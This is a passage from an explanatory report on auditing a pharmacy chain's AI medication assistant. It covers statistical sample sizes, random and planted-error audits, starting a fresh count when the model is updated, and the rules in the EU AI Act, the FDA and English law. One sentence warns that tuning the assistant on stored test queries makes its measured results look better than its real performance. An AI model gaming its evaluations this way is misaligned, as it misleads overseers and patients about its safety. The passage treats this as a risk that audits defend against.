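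The chain should decide in advance how many correct cases it needs before moving to the next stage. If Utah's physicians found no errors in the 250 requests they review beforehand in each group of medicines, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 83. If they also found none in the 1,000 later reviews, it could still be as high as about one in 420. These reviews are enough to expose a bad system, but they fall far short of establishing 99.999 percent accuracy.

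In the third stage, the sample has to be random, because pharmacists who check only odd-looking answers will miss the silent errors. The sample should also include queries the assistant handed over, since an assistant that hands over most of its work is of little use. The planted errors described earlier can show how many mistakes the auditors miss.

Patients and staff can report errors in any query, but only the errors they notice. An audit can show how many go unreported. Suppose pharmacists audit a tenth of all queries and find ten errors, three of which somebody had already reported. This suggests that about 30 percent of errors are reported, so 30 reports would mean about 100 errors in total. With only ten errors in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, but the audit would still show the chain that some errors go unreported.

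The chain needs 300,000 audited answers without an error to support a claim of 99.999 percent accuracy. How long that takes depends on how many answers it audits each day, and the model may change before it finishes. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and tests described above already cover GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. If a new version arrives every four months and the chain always adopts it, each version will build up the following record before it is replaced.

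| Audited answers a day | Time to reach 300,000 | Failure rate that four months without an error can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 years | 1 in 800 |
| 100 | 8 years | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 days | 1 in 40,000 |
| 5,000 | 60 days | 1 in 200,000 |

A chain with 1,000 queries a day would fall short of 99.999 percent even if it audited every answer. The last row would suit a chain with 50,000 queries a day that audits one in ten. At a minute per answer, those audits would require about ten full-time pharmacists.

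DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools that developers use in certification, has rules for when old evidence still counts. Zietsman describes three cases. If nothing relevant has changed, the approval stands. If only the tool's surroundings have changed, the applicant has to show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant has to analyse what the change affects and renew the approval for those parts. For the pharmacy chain, opening a branch beside a hospital changes the surroundings, while adopting a new model changes the tool. Nobody can yet say which of a language model's abilities an update has affected, so the chain has to start a fresh count when the model changes.

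The earlier audits can still reduce the work of the fresh count. The chain can run the new model on the 300,000 audited queries. Wherever its decision matches one that a pharmacist accepted, her verdict still applies. If the two models differ on 1 percent of queries, pharmacists have to check only 3,000 answers, which takes about 50 hours instead of 5,000. A program would have to compare the decisions, such as the drug and the dose, because the wording will nearly always differ.

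Stored queries also go out of date, and a change in the rules can make an accepted answer wrong. If developers keep adjusting the assistant until it does well on them, its results there will be better than in real use. The live audit therefore has to continue, with an error limit that the chain sets beforehand. If the assistant exceeds that limit, the chain goes back to the previous model or to having pharmacists approve every answer.

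### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to maintain it throughout their use. The provider has to state the accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The article sets no number, so a provider could state 99 percent and comply if that is appropriate for the task. A provider that states 99.999 percent has to be able to support that figure.

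These duties cover software that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment, which could include an assistant that recommends doses. They don't apply yet. The EU amended the act in 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission has published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk, but *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that guidance on the duties will come later.

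American rules for medical devices deal more directly with model changes. The Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a plan describing how its software may change and how the company will test each change. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one. The manufacturer proposes performance limits and the agency judges them for the particular device, so these rules don't set a general accuracy figure either.

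Other professions rely on supervision. Zietsman cites American Bar Association guidance that requires lawyers to understand the limits of AI tools and supervise their output. He also cites US banking guidance that asks for independent validation of models and continued monitoring against defined thresholds. He doesn't mention an accuracy requirement in either.

English law requires companies to make safety risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Ladkin (2008) notes that the British safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have done so for critical electronic systems. Meeting a numerical target may therefore not be enough. If the pharmacy's assistant were 99.999 percent accurate and a cheap dose check could prevent some of the remaining errors, the chain would still have to add the check.
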